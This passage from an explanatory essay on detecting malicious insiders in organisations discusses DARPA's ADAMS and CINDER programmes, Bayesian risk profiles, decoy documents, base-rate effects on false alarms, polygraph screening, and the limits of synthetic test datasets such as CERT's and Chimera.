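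The main attack the red team inserted into the September 2012 data was a plot by three insiders to steal technical files and start a company. Nine of the detector's top 50 user-days contained staged activity. The other 41 belonged to real employees whom the researchers presumed innocent, so even a detailed theft scenario can match plenty of ordinary work. For example, a team preparing a bid also exchanges messages and collects files. The detector gave no score to 33 of the month's 98 malicious user-days because they did not match its assumptions.

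Young and colleagues designed the detector without knowing what the red team would insert. But both groups drew on CERT's case studies, so the result is better evidence about plots that resemble known cases than about new ones.

Other scenarios require guessing someone's state of mind. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios* (Young, Memory and colleagues, 2014) describes a "Fraudster" as a person in a non-technical job who is under great personal stress and wants to keep the job while stealing. The detector infers the person's role from files, programs and web use. It treats repeated early logons and late logoffs as signs of anxiety, then checks for unusual email, browsing and file activity. The paper's "Saboteur" has a technical role, is openly hostile or has a rapidly shrinking circle of contacts, and abruptly destroys information or blocks access to it.

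Each extra condition excludes some innocent people, but people working to a deadline may also log on early and log off late. Over eight months of tests, PRODIGAL's general ensemble outperformed these specialised detectors. Malicious insiders can also adapt to monitoring, so a pattern drawn from past cases may not fit the next one.

### Personality, stress and job events

Another way to estimate intent is to start with what an employer knows about the person and enter it into a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. When the employer enters what it knows, the network updates the probabilities of the other variables.

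Axelrad, Sticha and colleagues built a Bayesian network with ADAMS funding, described in *A Bayesian Network Model for Predicting Insider Threats* (2013). Its central variable is "degree of interest", a person's relative risk of carrying out an insider attack. From 83 candidate predictors, they chose those that an employer could measure, that had an estimated correlation of at least 0.15 with degree of interest, and that added new information. Where they had no data on a predictor, two of the researchers estimated its correlation by comparing the predictor with similar ones.

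In this network, a demotion is a job stressor that raises perceived stress. Stress lowers job satisfaction, and lower satisfaction raises the degree of interest. Hostility, neuroticism, thrill-seeking and technical capability also raise the degree of interest, while agreeableness and conscientiousness lower it. The links are weak. Hostility has a correlation of 0.20 with degree of interest, which accounts for only 4% of the variation. The strongest correlation, 0.35 for rule-breaking against the organisation, accounts for about 12%.

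The validation is weaker still. Axelrad and colleagues surveyed 486 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The survey could not measure degree of interest, so they tested how well the network predicted bad behaviour at work, from taking long breaks to discussing confidential information with an unauthorised person. They expected respondents to lie about their own behaviour, so they asked what proportion of their colleagues would do such things, assuming that people think others behave as they do.

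The revised network assigned 35% of respondents to the correct level on a five-level scale of bad behaviour towards other people. Axelrad and colleagues compare this with 20% for random guessing. But no respondent was at the lowest level, so always choosing the most common of the other four would have been right at least 25% of the time. The network therefore has some ability to predict workplace behaviour, but the test doesn't show whether people with high scores attack their employers.

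Case studies seem to offer more direct evidence. *Identifying at-risk employees*, which presents another psychosocial model, reports that in many insider crimes, managers and coworkers had noticed stress, disgruntlement or other problems but had not raised an alarm. This is a good reason to take such signs seriously, although people who know about a crime may remember signs they would otherwise have forgotten.

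Case studies describe only malicious people, so they have the opposite gap from anomaly detectors. Axelrad and colleagues point out that CERT's work on known attackers had not established suitable base rates for the general population. If 60% of saboteurs had a visible grievance beforehand, grievances would be 12 times as common among saboteurs as among innocent employees in a company where 5% of innocent employees have one, but only twice as common in a company where 30% do. Elmrabit, Yang and colleagues (2020) combine technical, organisational and human factors in a Bayesian network. The extra factors could make a prediction more specific, but each needs the same comparison with innocent people.

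### Looking for a mission

Outside ADAMS, DARPA also requested ways to derive "the likely intent of inferred actions" and to forecast both malicious and non-malicious behaviour, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA plans to SMITE insider enemies* (2010). Calculating a likelihood ratio requires both forecasts.

In August 2010, DARPA issued a call for its Cyber Insider Threat programme, CINDER. According to Threatpost's *DARPA Project CINDER Targets Insider Threats*, the programme's premise was that adversaries had already compromised most systems and were doing apparently legitimate work on them. iTnews' *DARPA to hunt insider cyber threats* reports that DARPA described insiders as using "normal tactics to accomplish abnormal and malicious missions". DARPA's example missions included finding a store of sensitive data, retrieving documents from it and exfiltrating them.

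The target was therefore a series of actions, which investigators could look for without first suspecting anyone. Popular Science's *DARPA's Cyber Insider Threat Program Is the Agency's Great Hope* gives the reasoning: downloading one sensitive document looks harmless, but the larger mission should stand out from normal missions. This approach has an advantage over ADAMS's focus on people who turn, because someone who joined in order to spy never turns but still has to find and remove documents.

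A series of actions can be much stronger evidence than a single one, but it's easy to overestimate the difference. Suppose a theft has four steps: finding documents, opening them, collecting them and sending them off. Each step occurs on 30% of thieves' days and 10% of innocent people's days, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the steps were independent, all four together would have a ratio of 3⁴ = 81. But the steps also go together in ordinary work, such as when an engineer assembles a bid. If every thief who takes the first step completes the other three, and half of the innocent people who take it do too, the ratio is 0.30 ÷ (0.10 × 0.5) = 6.

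DARPA knew that broad detection methods could produce excessive false positives, but iTnews reports that it would accept high rates of them and let operators adjust how much each trigger counted. In a client alert, the law firm Reed Smith (2010) notes that DARPA's call referred to "tells" in poker, the small habits that give away a player's hand, and suggests that DARPA wanted systems that could separate malicious people from careless ones. The work was to begin with a study of missions and their traces, followed by a test system and then a demonstration in a real environment. The call set out a plan, so it contained no evidence that the approach would work.

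### Decoy files

A trap can raise the likelihood ratio by removing innocent reasons for an action. Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues, in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, describe a system that automatically creates enticing fake documents and stores them among real files. When someone opens a fake document, a hidden beacon in it sends the time and location to a server. The documents also contain fake login details, which trigger an alert if anyone uses them.

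Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so P(behaviour | innocent) should be very small. If innocent people open one on 1 in 100,000 user-days and thieves on 1 in 100, the likelihood ratio is 1,000, even though neither group opens decoys on most days. Innocent people may still open one out of curiosity or by carelessly clicking a search result. Using the fake login details inside is much harder to explain innocently, because it takes a second deliberate act. A decoy also has to tempt thieves without wasting colleagues' time, which is difficult because a document that interests one group may interest the other.

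Bowen and colleagues tested the decoys on honeypots, computers set up to be attacked, and attackers broke in. This shows that the method is feasible, but real insiders may be harder to fool because they know the files better than these intruders did.

*SCITE*, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, included a related idea called "active indicators". These are pieces of information sent to the whole workforce in the hope that malicious insiders will respond differently from everyone else. This lets analysts compare responses, but they still need to know how innocent people respond.

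### Inferring goals from actions

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe and want. Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Multi-Agent Simulation, Behavioral Forensics, and Trust-Aware Machine Learning*, add a version of it to security information and event management (SIEM), the software that organisations use to collect logs and correlate events. A program called TomAbd reasons backwards from a simulated employee's actions to the goals that could explain them. The intent signal is the probability of the likeliest goal:

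τ = max P(goal | actions so far)

Each approved event that could innocently explain the behaviour multiplies τ by 0.85, so two such events reduce it from 0.60 to 0.43. This reduction is small, given that one good explanation can remove nearly all the suspicion, as Marsh's new laptop did.

The system then adds up the evidence:

risk = 0.9 × behavioural deviation + 2.0 × τ + 1.5 × email evidence + small adjustments for anomalies and peer comparisons

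For an ordinary employee, the threshold for a confirmed alert starts at 4.24. It falls after a correct alert and rises after a false one. In the stricter versions, an alert also needs at least two kinds of evidence, so inferred intent alone can't trigger one.

Kausar and colleagues tested four versions on a simulated organisation of 42 people, eight of them malicious. These are averages over ten runs, with precision, recall and F1 calculated by person:

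| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alerts per run | Steps to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic log correlation | 0.405 | 0.950 | 0.567 | 33.7 | 20 |
| With inferred intent and email analysis | 0.633 | 1.000 | 0.774 | 49.3 | 16 |
| With stricter evidence rules added | 0.973 | 0.838 | 0.898 | 0.2 | 53 |
| With email analysis trained on Enron's emails | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.944 | 0.0 | 83 |

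The second version added email analysis as well as theory of mind, so theory of mind may not explain all of its improvement over the first. Kausar and colleagues did not isolate the contribution of inferred intent and do not claim to have measured it. The biggest reduction in false alerts came with the stricter evidence rules. The simulator also supplies signals about each agent's inner state alongside the logs, which no real office can do.

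The timing figures are doubtful. For the last version, the average longest delay before detection is 256 steps, yet each run lasted only 240. An earlier version of the paper reported that the Enron training cut detection time from 15 steps to about 10, but the later figures show that it slowed detection.

Kausar and colleagues also tested the framework on CERT's r4.2 data, which are synthetic, although they call them "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset". This test therefore also used a simulated company. The framework's F1 score by person was 0.675, compared with 0.609 for an isolation forest. The test did not use TomAbd, because CERT's logs do not include the simulated employees' inner states.

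### Leads and accusations

Defenders of these systems can answer many of the objections by saying that a detector only supplies leads. Young and colleagues call their results "starting points" for further analysis, and Senator and colleagues describe anomaly detection as the first stage of a process that then gathers more data. On this view, a detector has to direct an analyst to cases worth investigating, not establish intent. The analyst can then find out about the customer visit or the new laptop.

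The reply is convincing for unusual actions, which an inquiry can often explain, but less so for profiles. If a network flags Reyes because he is hostile, anxious and recently demoted, an inquiry may confirm all three without finding any wrongdoing. Axelrad and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone who fits a predictive profile commits a crime. An innocent person who fits one may have no way to clear up the suspicion, and an investigation could give an already unhappy employee another grievance.

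Homoliak and colleagues decline to judge whistle-blowers, who pose a different problem. An inquiry can establish what a whistle-blower did and why without settling whether it was malicious. For example, two analysts could agree that an employee copied a document to publish it but disagree about whether to call the employee malicious.

The CINDER programme defined an insider threat as activity "in support of an adversary mission or goal", as quoted in Dark Reading's *DARPA Soliciting Bids On Insider Threat Prevention*. Popular Science presented the programme as a response to the WikiLeaks disclosures, but someone who leaks documents to the public may not intend to help any adversary. More logs would not settle whether such a leak counts as an insider threat, because that depends on which goals an organisation should treat as hostile.

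## Why very few true cases produce many false alarms

Even a good detector will mostly flag innocent people, because nearly everyone it scores is innocent. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees scores 100,000 user-days over 20 working days, and 80 of those user-days are malicious. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag 72 of the 80 malicious user-days and 4,996 of the 99,920 innocent ones. Its precision would be 72 ÷ 5,068, or about 1.4%, so analysts would review about 70 alerts for each malicious user-day they found.

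Bayes' theorem gives the precision of any detector from its recall r, its false positive rate f and the base rate b:

precision = (b × r) ÷ [b × r + (1 − b) × f]

Here b × r is the share of all user-days that are malicious and flagged, and (1 − b) × f is the share that are innocent and flagged. In odds form, the chance of malice before an alert is 80 to 99,920, or 1 to 1,249. An alert multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, r ÷ f = 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, which raises them to about 1 to 69. For half the alerts to be true, the ratio would have to be 1,249. With recall still at 90%, that requires a false positive rate of 0.072%, or about one in 1,400 innocent user-days.

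| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72 | 4,996 | 1.4% |
| 1% | 72 | 999 | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| 0.072% | 72 | 72 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 72 | 10 | 88% |

Better recall barely improves precision. A detector that caught all 80 malicious days at the original 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 1.6%. The table's figures are also optimistic because they assume recall stays at 90%. In practice, raising the alert threshold to reduce false alarms also loses some true ones.

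If the false alerts fell at random, 64% of innocent employees would be flagged at least once within the 20 days. In practice, they probably cluster on people with unusual jobs, which spares many of their colleagues but repeatedly brings the same few people under suspicion.

Organisations rarely know their base rate, so a single figure for precision can mislead. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against faked audio and video, recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. In the example above, precision would be 0.4% with 20 malicious days and 5.5% with 320, although the detector's AUC would be the same.

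### Intrusion alarms and polygraphs

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is the classic statement of this argument in computer security. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 produces one false alarm a day, so even if a detector catches both intrusions, only two-thirds of its alarms are correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms are correct. Several of the detectors whose published results Axelsson compared had false positive rates ten to a thousand times higher than the scenario required.

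Axelsson expected security officers to start ignoring the alarms if half of them were false. He based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. He conceded that the scenario fits masqueraders less well, since they may leave traces in many more events than a quick network attack does. It also fits an insider who steals for weeks less well, for the same reason.

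The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the argument to screening government employees. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses them to infer whether the person is lying. The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index (the same measure as AUC) of 0.90. It calculated the results for a "suspicious" threshold, which fails many people, and a "friendly" one, which fails few.

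| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass | Spies among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 | 0.5% |
| Friendly | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 | 4.9% |

Even these results are optimistic, because the council thought real polygraph screening was very unlikely to reach 0.90. Its accuracy estimates came from 57 studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, in which the liar had one recent event to lie about. Screening questions are vaguer, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information.

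The council also applied the hypothetical test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Depending on the threshold, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty. A detective who has found the polygraph useful for years could therefore be badly wrong to recommend it for screening a workforce, where very few people are guilty.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that someone is not a spy. With the friendly threshold, 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or 0.08%, compared with 0.1% before anyone took the test. Yet the National Research Council found a widespread belief among federal officials that a pass "cleared" a person. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), FBI managers asked for random polygraph tests after the arrest of Aldrich Ames in 1994, but senior management refused, largely because they were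 concerned about false positives. The FBI never tested Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow at various times between 1979 and 2001. The council thought he would probably have passed even if he had taken three such tests in 15 years.

The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It expected some benefit from deterrence and confessions, which both depend on people believing that the test works.

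### Prevention instead of prediction

The shooting at Fort Hood, which DARPA used as its example for ADAMS, also led the Pentagon to ask its advisers how to predict such attacks. An appendix to the Defense Science Board's *Predicting Violent Behavior* (2012), "Prediction: Why It Won't Work", describes a base with 10,000 personnel, ten of whom are capable of extreme violence. A screening test flags either eight of the ten along with 1,598 other people, or two of the ten along with 39 others. These figures are the same as those in the polygraph example, so they are not independent evidence. The board added that no existing test for future violence was nearly as accurate as this hypothetical one.

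The board recommended threat management units, which are small teams with expertise in law enforcement, psychology and risk assessment. Colleagues report worrying behaviour, such as talking about suicide or trying to get a weapon, and the team assesses the report and plans how to reduce the risk. The Naval Criminal Investigative Service already had one, with three full-time agents, two part-time analysts and a psychologist at headquarters. Another 70 trained agents and investigators in the field worked on its cases alongside their other duties.

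Because attacks are rare, most people whom colleagues report will never attack anyone. But a false alarm does less harm if it leads to a conversation or an offer of help, and some of those people need help for other reasons. This approach suits violence better than theft. The board found that people planning an attack often make detectable preparations, and that colleagues or relatives often knew something was wrong. But an engineer who quietly copies drawings before changing jobs may give colleagues nothing to report.

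### Screening in stages

Organisations can test in stages before acting on an alert. A simple first test can rule out most of the innocent cases and leave the rest for a more accurate test, as when doctors follow a mammogram with a biopsy. The first test only has to leave a high enough proportion of true cases to make the second practical.

Suppose the company in the first example adds a second-stage detector, which also has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. The table shows the results if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, and if it instead flags 90% of the innocent days that the first detector flagged.

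| | Malicious days | Innocent days | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All user-days | 80 | 99,920 | 0.08% |
| After the first detector | 72 | 4,996 | 1.4% |
| After an independent second stage | 65 | 250 | 21% |
| After a second stage that repeats the first detector's mistakes | 65 | 4,496 | 1.4% |

The independent stage leaves about 315 cases to investigate instead of 5,068, although overall recall falls from 90% to 81%. The overlapping stage misses seven malicious days that the first detector flagged and does not improve precision. Its false positive rate across the whole company could still be 5%, if it flagged only 500 innocent days that the first detector had not flagged. A company therefore has to test the second stage on the cases that the first one flags, because testing each stage on the whole workforce would not reveal the overlap.

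Two detectors that analyse the same logs are likely to make the same mistakes, and both would flag Helen Marsh's activity on Tuesday evening. A phone call to her manager would add new information and could clear her in a minute. The National Research Council made independence a condition for combining tests, and found no suitable test to use between the polygraph and a full investigation.

Results for the last stage can also hide the workload of earlier stages. In *OrgForge-IT*'s simulated company, the language models DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both achieved an F1 of 0.80 for their final verdicts. But DeepSeek escalated three people for review, with a false positive rate of 2.1% on ordinary activity, while Llama escalated 41, with a rate of 81.3%.

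Another option is to wait for more evidence from the same source. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Suspicion Adds Up*, model an organisation that flags people only after their second or third contact with a decoy. If the number of decoys and the monitoring period stay fixed, a higher threshold produces fewer false detections but also catches fewer malicious insiders. If the organisation adds decoys or monitors for longer to make up for this, the advantage can disappear.

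These results come from a mathematical model rather than a workplace, and the model assumes that all innocent people contact decoys at the same rates. In a real office, an innocent person whose job involves searching shared folders might keep opening decoys, and would eventually reach any threshold.

### Recall measured on five insiders

Rarity also makes recall hard to measure. Suppose a detector catches all five insiders in a test. Its measured recall is 100%, but a much worse detector could have been lucky. If a detector's true recall is R and the cases are independent, the probability that it catches all five is R⁵. The usual 95% confidence interval extends down to the recall at which such a result would happen only 2.5% of the time:

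R⁵ = 0.025, so R = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.48

The test result is therefore consistent with a detector that misses half of all insiders. Another detector that caught three of the five would have an interval from about 15% to 95%, so the test could not show which is better. Even if a detector caught every insider, the test would need to include 36 of them for the lower limit to reach 90%.

Tests with so few true cases are common. For example, release 6.2 of the CERT data has five malicious users among 4,000, according to *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026). In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), the language models Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o each caught all four threats in the test, but with so few threats, their true recall could be as low as about 40%. They also wrongly flagged 10% and 45% of the harmless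 cases, respectively. Because threats were so rare, these false alarms reduced the models' average F1 scores to only 0.172 and 0.045.

Counting user-days can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a detector flags 72 of 80 malicious days, the formula for independent cases gives a confidence interval of 81% to 96% for the detection rate. But if those 80 days belong to five people who each repeat one method, the test has sampled only five ways of stealing. This is less of a problem for the false positive rate, which a company can measure on thousands of innocent employees. Neither rate's confidence interval accounts for the possibility that the insiders in the test are unlike real ones.

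### The cost of accusing the wrong person

A false alarm may end an employee's career if nobody can resolve it, though it does no harm if an analyst dismisses it in five minutes. The National Research Council cites a commission's finding that the CIA once had "several hundred unresolved polygraph cases", which led to the "practical suspension" of the officers concerned, sometimes for years.

In the 1990s, the FBI suspected Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, while looking for the spy who turned out to be Hanssen. CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* reports that someone had warned Moscow about an investigation, and Kelley was one of the few people who knew of it. Investigators secretly searched his house, tapped his phones and mistook a map of his jogging routes for a plan of places to leave documents. They arranged a polygraph test under a pretext, and he passed. Then an FBI agent posing as a Russian intelligence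 officer came to his door and offered to help him flee the country. Kelley reported the visit the next morning.

Kelley's lawyer told CBS News that the investigators treated both results as signs of a brilliant spy. That reasoning violates Bayes' theorem, because if failing the polygraph would have raised the probability that Kelley was guilty, passing it had to lower that probability, at least slightly. The tests could not work as separate stages of screening because the investigators interpreted every result in light of the same belief.

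In August 1999, investigators confronted Kelley, and the CIA suspended him with pay for about a year and a half. The FBI later exonerated him, and he returned to work. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, which refers to him only as a CIA suspect, considered the FBI's initial interest in him understandable given what it knew. But it found that the FBI became convinced of his guilt partly because it believed he had emerged from "an objective and scientific process". That process was a human investigation, but a high rank from a detector could easily inspire the same confidence. The mistake also helped the real spy, Hanssen, who resumed his work for Moscow in 1999. The FBI did not investigate him until late 2000.

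## Synthetic organisations as test data

DARPA's call for ADAMS ruled out synthetic data as a substitute for real logs, but DARPA later funded some. Company records raise legal, ethical and commercial problems even with the names removed. CERT and the company ExactData therefore built a generator that invents an organisation, its employees and the logs from their computers. Its makers' paper, *Bridging the Gap* (Glasser and Lindauer, 2013), describes the task as simulating the combined logs of every workstation in a large organisation over 500 days.

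Anyone may use invented logs, so research groups can compare detectors on the same data. The makers also know which entries are malicious, whereas in data from a real company an undiscovered thief counts as innocent. The public records of real people available at the time were too limited for ADAMS. Glasser and Lindauer considered commands typed by 50 users and file and program activity from 18 users, but both collections lacked important kinds of data, such as the social ties that some detectors analyse.

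### How the CERT generator works

The generator joins several models, each fairly simple:

| Component | What it determines |
|---|---|
| Relationship graph | Who reports to, works with, supports or is friends with whom |
| Asset graph | Which computers, files, printers and removable drives go with which people |
| Behaviour | How employees use those assets |
| Communications | Who contacts whom, given their current relationships |
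| Topics | What each employee reads on the web and writes about |
| Psychology | Fixed personality traits, and a level of job satisfaction that can change |
| Decoys | Bait files, and how people interact with them |
| Threat scenarios | What the few malicious employees do |

Each component is simple, but the components influence one another, which makes the company look complicated. Layoffs reduce the job satisfaction of employees who had ties to those laid off, and lower satisfaction makes employees less punctual. Employees' contacts also affect which topics interest them.

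Designers of such a generator can copy visible behaviour directly, for instance by matching the number of files that an average employee copies to a removable drive. This is easy to check against real logs. They can also simulate hidden causes, such as motives and preferences, and derive behaviour from them, but that requires a theory of why people act as they do. Glasser and Lindauer did both, using models of observable behaviour, findings from published studies, and their own "unvalidated but plausible theories of human behavior".

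They consulted counter-intelligence experts when writing the threat scenarios and extended the generator by hand for each one. According to *Combining Generated Data Models with Formal Invalidation for Insider Threat Analysis* (2014), generated insider data always starts from attack scenarios designed by people.

### From layoffs to log lines

One of CERT's scenarios concerns an employee whose group has lost many of its members to layoffs. The employee becomes less satisfied, grows angry with the company and uploads documents to the file-sharing service Dropbox, planning to profit from them. Here is how it might play out for an invented employee, Nadia Bell:

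| What happens in the simulation | What a detector receives |
|---|---|
| Six of Bell's colleagues lose their jobs | Their logs stop, and their names disappear from the staff directory |
| Bell's job satisfaction falls | Nothing |
| Bell becomes less punctual | Logons at 09:20 or 09:40, where 08:55 was usual |
| Bell decides to take documents for personal gain | Nothing |
| Bell uploads the documents | Web log entries showing uploads to Dropbox |

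Of the two hidden steps, only job satisfaction is a variable in the simulation. The generator records its hidden variables along with the logs, so a researcher could test whether a detector can estimate satisfaction from punctuality. Bell's plan to profit appears only in the description of the scenario. If the makers changed that description so that Bell was uploading samples of her own work with her manager's permission, every log line could stay the same, but the correct label would change from malicious to innocent.

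### Three releases and five scenarios

CERT Division's *Insider Threat Test Dataset* (2020) groups the data by the release of the generator that produced them. Three of the most widely used datasets differ greatly in how many insiders they contain:

| Release | Employees | Malicious insiders | Share malicious | Different scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 7% | 3 |
| 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 5% | 4 |
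| 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 0.125% | 5 |

Release 6.2 has one insider for each of these scenarios:

1. An employee who has never used removable drives or worked late starts doing both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves.
2. An employee browses job sites, approaches a competitor for work, and copies far more data than usual to a removable drive before leaving.
3. A disgruntled system administrator uses a removable drive to put a keylogger, a program that records typing, on a supervisor's computer. The next day the administrator logs in as the supervisor, sends an alarming email to the whole organisation and leaves.
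4. An employee logs on to a colleague's computer, searches for interesting files and emails them to a home address, more and more often over three months.
5. A member of a group hit by layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox, as Bell did.

Release 5.2 lacks the Dropbox scenario, and release 4.2 lacks both that scenario and the one about a colleague's computer. The administrator who logs in as the supervisor is both a malicious insider and a masquerader, so the collection mixes two problems that detectors may handle very differently.

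The choice of release has a large effect on precision. Suppose a detector flags 90% of malicious employees and 5% of innocent ones. In release 4.2 it would flag 63 insiders and about 47 innocent people, a precision of 58%. In release 6.2 it would flag four or five insiders and about 200 innocent people, a precision of about 2%. Release 6.2 is much closer to DARPA's assumption that 0.1% of users are malicious. Release 4.2 has more cases for measuring recall, but its 70 insiders follow only three scripts, so a detector that learns one script can find many of them without getting better at finding new kinds of insider.

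### What the makers could not reproduce

Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data, and they describe their choices of parameters for the generator as "largely ad hoc". An exception was the behaviour around decoy files, which they based on statistics from a published study of users.

The text was crude. Early emails and web pages consisted of words drawn from Wikipedia articles, weighted towards those most typical of each article. Later versions used whole sentences. This might have been enough to test a simple program that sorts documents by topic, but the ADAMS teams wanted more sophisticated analysis, including of sentiment, and random sentences from an encyclopaedia don't express feelings such as resentment.

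The data were also much cleaner than the real logs that ADAMS later used. Glasser and Lindauer had added some inconsistencies on purpose, but those in the real logs arose in different places. Synthetic data can omit faults in the monitoring software, such as a sensor that stops recording for an afternoon. A detector trained only on clean data may treat such a gap as strange behaviour by the employee.

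The company's social network also departed from the expected pattern. In many real networks, a few people have many connections and most have few, in proportions that follow a mathematical rule called a power law. The makers tuned the friendship network to follow three such laws. But employees also email their managers and project teams, and once the generator added those links, the combined network no longer followed the laws. This could matter for detectors like PRODIGAL's, which search email networks for unusual groups. Glasser and Lindauer note that the laws come from networks such as blogs and campaign donations, so a real office may not follow them either.

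### Confirming a pattern and discovering what it means

These faults are all matters of degree, and a better generator could reduce them. Glasser and Lindauer also identify a more basic limit. They consider synthetic data much better suited to testing *confirmatory* hypotheses than *exploratory* ones. In their example, a confirmatory hypothesis would be that a detector can find the users who rank in the top 0.1% by how often they use removable drives. An exploratory hypothesis would be that those users are more likely than others to be malicious.

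In release 6.2, the top 0.1% is four people. Anyone can count the drive connections in the logs to check whether the detector found the right four. Checking whether those four include any of the five insiders is just as easy, but the result would only reflect the scenarios the dataset's makers wrote. Three of their five scenarios involve a removable drive. If all five had been about email instead, heavy drive use would suggest innocence.

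The makers of a synthetic organisation also set its likelihood ratios, because they choose how often malicious and innocent people do each thing. If the insider uploads files to Dropbox every other day and innocent employees do so on 1 day in 1,000, an upload has a likelihood ratio of 500. If innocent employees do so on 1 day in 5, the ratio is 2.5. Both companies are plausible, but a detector that relied on Dropbox uploads would look excellent in the first and nearly useless in the second.

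Makers of synthetic data need to know what a detector looks for to build a good confirmatory test, but in an exploratory test the same knowledge could lead them to plant what the detector will find. Glasser and Lindauer compromised by asking the detection teams which features of the data seemed unrealistic and then adjusting the generator. The ADAMS teams found the data useful for developing their software and checking that its parts worked together, but not for exploration. Glasser and Lindauer concluded that success on such data confirms, at best, that a detector finds threats that match their own models of malicious and normal behaviour.

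Tests on synthetic data can be circular, as a later generator shows. In *Towards Validation of Insider Threat Identification Algorithm with Synthetic Data*, Nikiforova and Zabiniako (2024) simulated 20 users over 30 days. Nineteen did ordinary work, some of it rare, such as printing a document. The twentieth, Miranda Hyena, also performed three actions that nobody else performed, named "maliciousAction1" to "maliciousAction3". Their own algorithm, which looks for improbable actions, ranked Hyena first and identified the four sessions that contained those actions. This confirms that the software can tell actions unique to one user from actions that are merely rare. It doesn't show whether the software can detect theft, since the results would be the same if the three actions had harmless names.

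### Chimera's simulated employees

Language models can replace random sentences and hand-written routines. In *Chimera*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) have the employees played by agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan tasks and software tools to carry them out. They simulated three organisations with 20 employees each for a month: a studio making a shooting game, a financial firm designing an investment fund, and a medical institution collecting health records and studying seasonal flu.

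Each employee has a role, a personality type and at least two agents, one that plans the work and one that does it with a browser, a terminal and files. The employees agree on a monthly plan, refine it into weekly plans and write their own daily schedules, which they revise after talking to colleagues. Each evening the agents summarise the day, and the summary is added to their instructions for the next day.

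A malicious employee follows the same routine but also receives an attack objective. The program looks for a good moment in that employee's schedule, inserts the attack and labels the resulting log entries. Yu and colleagues based the 15 kinds of attack on public records of real incidents. Only six involve what they call traitors, who abuse their own access. Four involve masqueraders, two involve careless employees and three combine several methods.

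Yu and colleagues showed five security experts 100 log entries from each of several datasets and asked them to rate realism from 1 to 5. Chimera averaged 4.20, almost the same as the 4.25 for a dataset recorded from human volunteers. CERT averaged 1.78, mainly because its text was meaningless. One CERT email in the paper is a string of sentences about the ballet *Sylvia*, while a Chimera email discusses the timetable and risks of a software project. The experts agreed closely, so the improvement in the text seems genuine. But the two questions printed in the paper were about whether the entries fit a normal working day and could have come from a real company, not whether a real thief would act like the simulated one.

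Other evidence of realism is weaker. Yu and colleagues compressed the logs and calculated 1 − (compressed size ÷ original size), which came to 77.9% for Chimera and 41.2% for CERT. Repetitive text compresses better, so the higher figure means that Chimera's logs are more repetitive, though Yu and colleagues interpret it as a sign of varied behaviour. The number of logons is also odd. Chimera's dataset contains about 200 million logons by 60 employees in a month. Even if each organisation ran three times, once with each of the language models that the researchers tried, that would be about 37,000 logons per person per day.

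The choice of language model also changed the simulated employees' habits. Those run by DeepSeek V3 finished work at 22:47 on average, about three hours later than those run by GPT-4o, because they got stuck repeatedly revising documents. A detector could easily misclassify this late work as a thief's activity.

Yu and colleagues then tested four existing detectors, all of which learn from labelled examples. DS-IID, the most elaborate, combines an LSTM with an autoencoder. The table gives their F1 scores:

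| Detector | Game studio | Financial firm | Medical institution | CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.744 | 0.691 | 0.717 | 0.907 |
| Convolutional network | 0.808 | 0.809 | 0.817 | 0.924 |
| Graph network | 0.699 | 0.707 | 0.702 | 0.935 |
| DS-IID | 0.823 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.955 |

The abstract of an earlier version of *Chimera*, by Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), gives average scores of 0.83 on Chimera and 0.99 on CERT, and *OrgForge-IT* repeats them. However, the scores in both versions' tables average about 0.76 and 0.93, and the 2026 abstract no longer gives averages. The gap between the two datasets is about the same with either pair of averages, so Chimera's data seem harder for these detectors.

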